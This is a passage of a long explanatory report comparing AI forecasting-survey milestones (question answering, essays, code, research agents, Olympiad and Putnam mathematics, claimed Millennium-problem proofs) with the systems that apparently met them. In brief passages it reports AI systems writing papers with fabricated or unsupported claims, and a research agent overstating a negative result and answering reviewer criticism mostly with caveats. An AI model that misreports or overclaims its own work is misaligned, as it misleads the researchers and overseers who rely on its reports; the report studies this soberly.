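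The team's test was easier than the milestone. For real scenes, it used between 20 and 62 photographs from a handheld phone and held back one in eight to check the results, so the held-back views tended to lie between views used in training. The survey's example is a walk through a house, generated from a video that took a very different path. The new path would show areas behind furniture and in corners that the first video never showed, and NeRF would have no information about what is there.

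Under the lenient reading, NeRF met this milestone in March 2020, nearly eight years before the median date. Photographs are a fair substitute for video frames, so the main difference between NeRF's task and the milestone is how far the new angle was from the old ones. The milestone has no date under the strict reading.

NeRF is a specialist system that needs separate training for each scene. The same algorithm can learn any scene from scratch, but the task is the same each time, and its formula for light along a ray would be useless for anything except pictures of 3D spaces.

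Later video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora (2024) and Google's Veo, have the opposite strengths. One model can produce many kinds of scene without training on each, and it can fill in a corner that the camera missed. However, it fills that corner with a plausible guess, and the milestone requires a video of "the same scene". A convincing test would compare the generated walk through a house with real footage of the second path.

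## Questions, essays, code and research tasks

Eleven of the milestones concern answering questions, writing essays, programming and doing research. Six date from 2016, and AI Impacts had added the other five by 2023. Nearly all require producing text or code. For every milestone with a date of first success, except sorting, the first system to succeed was built on a language model.

The table covers the six older milestones, with medians from Grace and colleagues.

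| Milestone | Main condition | 2016 median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | Beat a topic expert who has internet access, using answers found online | 7.2 years (August 2023) | No date | December 2021, WebGPT | Adapted general model |
| Open-ended factual questions | The same | 9.8 years (March 2026) | No date | December 2021, WebGPT | Adapted general model |
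| Questions with no definite answer | Give good answers | 10 years (mid-2026) | November 2022, ChatGPT | November 2022, ChatGPT | General-purpose model |
| School history essay | Earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors | 9.6 years (early 2026) | No date | March 2023, GPT-4 | General-purpose model |
| Simple Python programs | Write concise, efficient, readable code, given only a specification and examples | 8.2 years (August 2024) | No date | July 2021, Codex | Adapted general model |
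| Sorting | Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training, without being given the form of the solution | 6.2 years (August 2022) | No date | By February 2023, a purpose-built network | Specialist system |

### Answering questions

In the survey, a factoid question has a short answer, such as the name of the poison in oleander plants. An open-ended factual question needs an explanation, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave. Both kinds must be easy to look up. The system must find its answers on the internet and do better than an expert on the topic with internet access.

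In 2011, before the survey, IBM's Watson, a system built to answer quiz questions, beat two former champions on the American television show *Jeopardy!* Neither side had internet access, so Watson's win doesn't satisfy these milestones. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, doesn't satisfy them either, because it could not look anything up.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. It answers a question in three stages:

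1. At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the part of the web page it is viewing. It replies with a command, such as to search, follow a link or scroll.
2. When it finds something useful, it can quote the passage, which the software saves as a reference.
3. Once it stops browsing, it receives the question and the saved passages and writes an answer from them.

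GPT-3 didn't know the browser's commands, so OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two of the model's answers. From these they trained a second model to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

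The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

Most of the test questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time when compared with answers by people using the same browser, and 69% of the time when compared with the top-voted Reddit answers. An earlier system's answers were preferred to the Reddit answers only 23% of the time, although it used much less computing power. The 56% figure is more useful for judging the milestone because WebGPT and the people it was compared with had the same browser and instructions and wrote in a similar style.

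The people in that comparison were contractors, not experts on each topic, so WebGPT meets the open-ended milestone only under the lenient reading. It qualifies there because a contractor with a search engine can find most of what an expert would say about an easily searched question.

The date for factoid questions is less certain. Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Ordinary factoid questions, such as one about oleander, are easier because the web has fewer false answers to them than to questions about popular myths. Looking up a fact also takes less skill with the browser than researching an explanation, which WebGPT had done as well as people. A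 scorer who considers TruthfulQA a fair sample of factoid questions would credit the milestone to a later chatbot with web access instead of WebGPT.

An expert with a search engine will rarely get an easily searched factoid wrong, so a system can do almost no better except by being faster. There may therefore never be a date when that milestone was met under a fully strict reading.

WebGPT is an adapted general model, because OpenAI trained a separate version of GPT-3 for browsing and answering.

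The third kind of question has no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct or how safe it is to see a chiropractor. The survey requires good answers to these, but no comparison to experts or web search. ChatGPT could meet this milestone at its release, but not the other two, because it had no web access. It typically described the competing explanations and how much support each had. Levermore counted all three question milestones as met by February 2023. No formal test supports that date for this one, but the public could try ChatGPT on any question.

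WebGPT may have met the same milestone a year earlier. In one published example, it explained why people consider some words bad, and began by saying there is no single answer. But it also had a command that let it mark a question as nonsense or controversial and end the search without answering, so it is unclear how many questions of this kind it would have answered. If WebGPT counts, the first system to meet the milestone was an adapted general model rather than a general-purpose one.

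### The history essay

By February 2023, ChatGPT had been public for three months, and several teachers had marked its work. Besides the whaling essay, two of its history essays had received 9 out of 20 or less from another teacher, and a university essay on social policy had received 53%, a bare pass. Levermore therefore marked the milestone unmet, reasoning that someone would have publicised a ChatGPT essay that earned a high grade. This is a fair inference, because so many students were using ChatGPT.

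Almost immediately, a reader sent him essays by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and he agreed that they were good enough. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which came too late for his cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a university-level exam for high-school students that includes essays.

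GPT-4 meets the history essay milestone under the lenient reading. However, the exam grade also depends on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on both English exams, which also depend heavily on essays. Dating the milestone under a strict reading would require several teachers to grade complete history essays without knowing who or what wrote them.

The condition about plagiarism detectors is easier to satisfy, because in 2016 the term meant software that searches for copied passages, and GPT-4 mostly writes new sentences. Schools now also use software designed to detect AI writing, but the survey question doesn't include it.

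### Short Python programs

OpenAI made Codex by further training a version of GPT on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and a program checks the result with about eight tests on average.

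The team generated n = 200 solutions to each problem and counted how many, c, passed every test. From this they estimated the chance that at least one of k solutions would be correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score on HumanEval is the average over all problems.

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | Near 0% |
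| GPT-J | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, with more training on correct functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The scores for 100 attempts are generous. If only two of 200 solutions to a problem are correct, the one-attempt score is 1%, while the 100-attempt score is 75%. A user without tests would need another way to choose an attempt. When the researchers picked the one to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability, it was correct 44.5% of the time.

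HumanEval includes problems about as hard as simple job interview questions, and many are harder to get right than quicksort, a standard sorting method common in public programs. This is good reason to think that Codex met the milestone in July 2021 under the lenient reading. However, the tests measured only whether its programs worked, and the milestone also requires them to be concise, efficient and readable.

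There is also disagreement about the words "given only", which limit the system to a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex had probably seen thousands of quicksort programs in training. Levermore took the restriction to apply to what the system receives after training, just as the StarCraft question gives the system a video of the screen without limiting what it learned from. A reader who had worked through the milestones with him initially disagreed. If the restriction covers training too, no large language model trained on public code can qualify, and the milestone has no date under that reading.

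Codex is a general model adapted to code, which Chen and colleagues call "a specialized GPT model". Surprisingly, they found that starting from GPT's weights made training faster but did not improve the final result compared with training on code from scratch. A specialist trained only on the same code would have done about as well, so Codex is weak evidence that broad training was necessary.

GPT-J could change the milestone's classification. This open language model came out shortly before Codex and was trained on a wide mixture of text, about 8% of it from GitHub. It had no separate training for code, so it counts as a general-purpose model. It solved far fewer HumanEval problems than Codex, but a model can write quicksort without a high HumanEval score. A scorer who tested GPT-J only on the simplest algorithms might find that it met the milestone first.

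### Sorting long lists

The sorting milestone belongs to a line of research on small neural networks that learn algorithms from examples. The survey question mentions three such networks. Neural GPUs had learned to add numbers much longer than those in their training data. Neural Turing Machines could not sort lists much longer than those they were trained on. Neural Programmer-Interpreters could, but they were trained on step-by-step records of a sorting program running, which showed them much of the method.

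Levermore counted the milestone as met by February 2023, which is the latest possible date rather than the date of a known demonstration. His evidence was a system other than a language model. A reader who first questioned his verdict deferred to him after looking at this evidence.

A small network suits this task because its developers choose every training example, so they can prove that the test lists were longer than any in training. They can also design it to repeat the same operation as often as needed, so that a longer list just takes more steps. A large language model has probably seen lists of many lengths, and it writes out a sorted list number by number, so a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each number right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of sorting a list of 1,000 correctly.

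A language model can avoid those errors by writing a sorting program and running it, but the survey deliberately covers that ability in a separate milestone, the one on writing Python code that sorts. This milestone is about a network that has itself learned to sort.

### The five milestones added by 2023

In Grace and colleagues' wording of the five newer milestones, the AI system gets a one-sentence description for three tasks: fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw, and running a study and writing it up. It gets a set of specifications for the payment site and the published study for the replication. None of the five allows further human input.

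These conditions describe an agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop and responds to the results until it ends the loop itself. A system that can turn any research question into a paper has to read, plan, program and write, so it can hardly be a specialist. Fine-tuning is the main exception, because a fixed script could ignore the sentence and follow the same recipe every time. For most of the five milestones, the wording largely determined in advance which kind of system could meet them, which matters when counting general and specialist firsts.

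| Milestone | 2023 forecast median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it scores higher on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 | No date | 2026 at the latest, Claude Opus 4.8 and other agents | General-purpose model |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | No date | No date | None yet |
| Find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | Within 10 years | No date | August 2025, AI Cyber Challenge finalists | Adapted general model |
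| Replicate a paper from a leading machine-learning conference | 12 years (2035) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Run a study and write a paper that such a conference could accept | 19 years (2042) | No date | No date | None yet |

#### Fine-tuning a language model

Agents now routinely fine-tune models as part of larger projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a research question about the personas of language models. The agent fine-tuned open models and managed the rented processors without help, though it was not trying to raise a benchmark score.

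PostTrainBench (2026) is closer to the milestone. In this benchmark, agents get a fixed amount of time to train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. But according to the leaderboard, someone had to prompt the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped early, so it had human input. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this claim isn't in the model's 81-page system card, and it's unclear from "helped" how much of the work people did.

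The lenient date is the latest possible one, because an earlier agent may well have done the same with a simpler recipe. No published run seems to have produced a benchmark gain from a one-sentence instruction without human help.

#### The payment site and the security flaw

The closest result to the payment site is an iPhone app that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released by itself in 2026, in an earlier experiment by the same group. A payment site must also be secure, and one that appears to work may still leak card details. Payment companies also check the identity of the business behind an account, which is an obstacle unrelated to the agent's ability. A fair test could use a payment company's test mode and have outsiders look for security problems. Without such a test, the milestone has no date, though it may well be feasible already.

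The clearest evidence on security flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems searched widely used open-source software without human help. They found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11.

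These systems combined general-purpose language models with established tools for analysing programs, so they are adapted general models. They received their tasks in a fixed format rather than as a sentence, so the strict reading has no date. The lenient reading also assumes that at least one of the patched projects had more than 100,000 users, which is likely because the software is widely used.

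#### Replicating a machine-learning paper

PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. The agents have to rebuild the experiments from scratch without the authors' code. A language model marks each attempt against a detailed rubric that the papers' authors helped to write. The best agent in the original tests averaged 21%, and agents did worse than doctoral students on a subset of the papers.

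A rubric gives credit for parts of a replication, so an agent can earn 21% without reproducing any paper's result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to the milestone. It takes one number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. An agent succeeds if it gets that number, within a stated tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. It receives the paper, whatever the authors released, and up to 96 hours on a high-end processor.

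| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from the logs and saved outputs, because an agent's own report might be wrong. Its grades mostly agreed with those of human graders. Across four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

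Failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so lack of time was rarely the problem. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. With code and data but no weights, the two strongest agents still got at least a partial result on about two-thirds of the papers.

People can't replicate every paper either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. That is much higher than the agents' 15%, though the two sets of papers were different.

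The results probably understate what AI could do in September 2026, because none of the four agents used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Recent models have reached nearly the maximum score on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the released code of papers already known to be reproducible. A very lenient scorer could count this as meeting the milestone, which does not rule out using the original code. But the milestone describes a system that can be given a study from a leading conference, and CORE-Bench leaves out the papers that don't reproduce. Even RECLAIM's successes do not meet the milestone as worded, because one number from the cheapest suitable experiment is less than a whole study.

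#### Papers that passed peer review

Two AI systems have produced papers that reviewers accepted, but neither result quite fits the last milestone.

Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 generated, ran and wrote up its own experiments. Its developers submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers came from AI. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The milestone requires work that meets the standard of the main conference, and workshops accept shorter and less finished papers.

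Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. This venue is much closer to what the milestone requires. But people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence than it sounds. NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 submissions would be accepted 88% of the time.

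Using AI reviewers makes this worse. In one study that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, language models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 manuscripts written by six research systems. Human reviewers then read those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

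#### A test with the original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They gave the agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so it could not find the answers online, and asked an author of each paper to judge the agent's work. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data.

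For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full web access. It could start other copies of itself to help, and it could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the twelve collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected it to get stuck on technical errors.

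The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The authors thought the agent's initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own, but the agent dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it claimed after a few failed attempts that no good detector of the kind it sought could exist, which Viet Nguyen, the judging author, called "a huge leap".

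More time or money would probably not have helped, since both runs ended with over half the model budget unspent. The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human judges, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its claims. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

A second run repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. It used the whole model budget in just over two days and had similar problems, although it found a suitable real-world dataset. This makes it less likely that the failure was specific to one model or its software.

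The result warrants caution because it rests on two research questions, and the judges, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The organisers have published the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs, so others can check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

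The contrast between engineering and judgement fits how the leading labs describe their own work. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both say their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide themselves which results to trust.

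## Mathematics and physical laws

Of the 32 milestones on their list in 2016, researchers gave the longest median forecasts for two in mathematics, the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems. The medians come from the two surveys by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts later added a third mathematics milestone, which was to solve a long-standing open problem.

| Milestone | Main condition | Forecast median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
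|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Perform as well as the best human entrants | 2050 (2016 survey) | December 2025, AxiomProver | November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 | Specialist system (strict); adapted general model (lenient) |
| Publishable theorems | Routinely and autonomously choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 (2016 survey); 2045 (2023 survey) | No date | October 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model | General-purpose model |
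| Long-standing open problem | Solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | September 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model | September 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model | General-purpose model |
| Laws of a virtual world | Spend time in the world, then write down its differential equations | 2031 (2016 survey); 2035 (2023 survey) | No date | April 2025, AI-Newton | Specialist system |

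### Formal proofs and proofs in prose

A machine can prove theorems in a formal language or in ordinary prose. The usual formal language is Lean, which can express a theorem and its proof precisely enough for software to check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

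Lean gives a learning program what the rules of chess gave AlphaZero, a reliable verdict on every attempt. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses it in this way:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from prose into Lean, with many versions of each, to produce some 80 million practice statements. A bad translation does little harm, because the program can still try to prove or disprove it.
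2. A neural network looks at what remains to be proved, suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need.
3. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero's explores the most promising steps.
4. Lean checks the result, and the network trains on whatever it has managed to prove or disprove.
5. If a problem is too hard, the program generates many variants of it and trains on those, sometimes for days, before trying again.

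A single step can split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. AlphaProof charges one point per step and judges the position by its hardest part. If a step leaves the parts s₁, …, sₖ, its value is

−1 + min(V(s₁), …, V(sₖ))

where V is 0 for a part that is already proved. This steers the search away from steps that leave one very hard part among many easy ones.

DeepMind built a separate program for geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the first version, AlphaGeometry, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. A deduction engine derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or a line and the engine tries again. The model learned which additions help by training on about 100 million theorems that the team generated from random diagrams. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems,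 compared with 10 for the previous best program.

A language model that reasons in prose doesn't need a translation, but it has no kernel to catch its mistakes. Training it only to get the right final answer is not enough, since a bad argument can lead to a right answer and many problems ask for a proof only. OpenAI and Google have published little about how they deal with this. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained a model to mark proofs the way human experts do, and another to check whether the faults it named were real. They then trained the prover with the reward

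R = αR_Y + βR_Z

where R_Y is the mark for the proof, R_Z is a mark for the prover's own assessment of it, and α and β are fixed weights. A prover that admits a gap in its argument therefore earns more than one that hides it. On hard problems, the system writes many proofs, checks each one dozens of times and revises the best.

### The Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

Both general and specialist systems have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that isn't on AI Impacts' list. The contest has six problems worth seven points each.

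| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | OpenAI's experimental model | Google's Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Lowest score for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Formal versions written by people | Official text | Official text |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
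| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Three former medallists, engaged by OpenAI | The Olympiad's own coordinators |

In 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, but neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The score would have been much lower under the human time limit. A year later, both language models kept to that limit and worked from the same text as the students, which is a bigger change than the seven extra points. Both models failed on the last problem, and five students got full marks.

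AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 are specialist systems. OpenAI described its entrant as a general reasoning model not built for the Olympiad, though nobody outside the company could test this. Google trained its model further on proofs and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so a strict scorer could call it an adapted general model.

Formal provers also improved that year. Harmonic, a start-up, reported Lean proofs of five of the six 2025 problems. According to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, Harmonic released its prover, Aristotle, that October. The 2025 results are therefore evidence that general models had caught up with formal provers, not that the formal method had failed.

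### The Putnam competition

The Putnam has twelve problems worth ten points each, in two three-hour sessions. Graders give little credit for incomplete arguments, and most entrants score in the single digits. The best human score in December 2024 was 90.

On 27 November 2025, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 paper, with eleven complete solutions and small errors in the twelfth. That is far above the best human score. But the problems and their solutions had been online for almost a year, and the model may have seen them in training. DeepSeek also used far more computation than a single attempt needs, and the contest's graders didn't mark the proofs. The result meets the milestone only under the lenient reading.

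AxiomProver had a cleaner test because no solutions existed to copy. Axiom, a company founded in March 2025, ran the prover on the new paper on 6 December 2025, the day of the contest. The company says it had eight Lean proofs when the contest ended, nine by noon the next day and all twelve within days. Lean's check replaces the graders and is stricter about gaps, as long as the Lean version of each problem matches the original.

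AxiomProver solved all twelve problems, but it took days. The survey question sets no time limit, just as the StarCraft question sets no limit on speed, so AxiomProver meets the milestone under the strict reading. If performing as well as the best entrants means finishing in six hours, only eight solutions count, for 80 points, which is a little below the previous year's top score. The milestone would then need a later date, and the first system to meet it might be a general-purpose model.

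The kind of system is also less certain than the date. DeepSeekMath-V2 is an adapted general model, because it is a broadly trained language model with further training on proofs. Axiom trained its own models to be good at mathematics, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. A system for writing Lean proofs is a specialist system under the four classes, but if Axiom started from someone else's language model, its system would be an adapted general model too.

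General-purpose models were close behind and may have been ahead. The Numina-Lean-Agent paper reported in January 2026 that its system had also solved all twelve of the 2025 problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 without extra training. The system relied on Lean and tools built for Lean, so the combination is an adapted general model. OpenAI's Olympiad model had written gold-level proofs in prose in July 2025, four months before DeepSeek's announcement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given that model a Putnam paper and published the marks. If it had, a general-purpose model might hold this milestone.

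### What counts as a long-standing problem

Whether the open-problem milestone has been met depends on how famous the problem has to be. Smithsonian Magazine reports that earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem from 1946, one of hundreds associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. At eighty years old, the problem was clearly long-standing, and a lenient scorer might count the milestone as met on that basis.

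But that scorer would also have to accept a much older result. In 1996 William McCune's EQP, a specialist system that searched for proofs in algebra, settled the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since the 1930s. This was twenty years before the first survey. The researchers whose median estimate in 2023 was 27 years can't have had such problems in mind. The question's example is a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, so it makes sense to require a result of that importance under both readings.

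### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved one of the seven. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations stop making sense. The official problem has four versions, A to D. A and B require a proof that this never happens when no outside force acts. C and D require an example in which it does happen, with or without a smooth outside force.

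OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an example for C and D, which allow an external force f. The fluid starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. For any flow that blows up, one can rearrange the equation to find the f that would produce it, but usually that f blows up as well, which the rules forbid. The hard part is to find a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous but cancel so exactly that the remaining f stays smooth.

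OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as a sign that the company doubts whether a forced example qualifies. That inference seems weak, since version C explicitly allows the force.

#### How the agents worked

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, giving different groups different versions of each problem. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them soon solved an easier problem, showing that a fluid with no viscosity can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the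 others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished some 88 hours after the first agents had started, having generated about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Lean was thus used after the proof had been found, whereas in AlphaProof it guides the search from the beginning.

People chose the problem, moved the agents and decided which ideas to spread, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone supplying a step of the proof. The milestone doesn't require the machine to work alone, so this much steering doesn't disqualify the result.

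Outsiders can't settle where the ideas in the proof came from, which affects how much of the achievement belongs to the machine but not whether the proof is right. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that nobody looked at the pair's work before they released it, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ considerably.

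#### What outsiders know about the proof and the model

Mathematicians were confident in the result mainly because anyone can run the Lean code, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page written proof was correct but struggled to get any understanding from it.

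A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. The independent support is therefore for the code, and the argument in the paper could still have a gap.

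OpenAI has disclosed very little about the model. Its training began on 28 August and continued during the attempt, and the agents switched to a newer version partway through. OpenAI calls it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and says it did unusually well on benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests a broad model. The company hasn't said how large it is or how much of its training was mathematics. There is no sign of a separate version for this problem, so it counts as a general-purpose model, though this classification relies on OpenAI's own account.

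### Later claims

The Navier–Stokes proof was the first of a series.

| Announced in 2026 | Claim | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI: about 720 manuscripts on open problems | Lean proofs for many, not for all |
| 26 October | OpenAI: the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
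| 26 October | OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory exists | Five physicists accepted it on 10 November; a critic disputes that it is the right theorem |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude: the Riemann hypothesis | Certified on 21 November |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster: Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force | Part of the proof still unreleased |

The Yang–Mills claim is an example of what Lean can't check. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces, and its Millennium problem has two parts, to show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have done only the first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists whom OpenAI had brought together compared the million lines of Lean with the problem and were satisfied. They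 also said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code contains the wrong theorem. Under the official problem statement, "weak existence" counts only if the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI has established only weak existence. Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but expects the second part to take much longer. Nobody claims that the whole problem is solved, so the result doesn't affect the survey milestone, whether or not Woit is right about the first part.

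The Riemann hypothesis result has been checked the most thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the approach, which extends a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof needs a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that by the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had supplied.

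The day after, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had made four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's version, word for word.
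- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The evidence that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved is stronger than the evidence for Navier–Stokes, partly because the statement existed before anyone had a reason to get it wrong. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, not the more general version Alpöge also claims to have proved. He used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026). The Clay Institute, whose rules predate such systems, had not decided whether to award him the prize.

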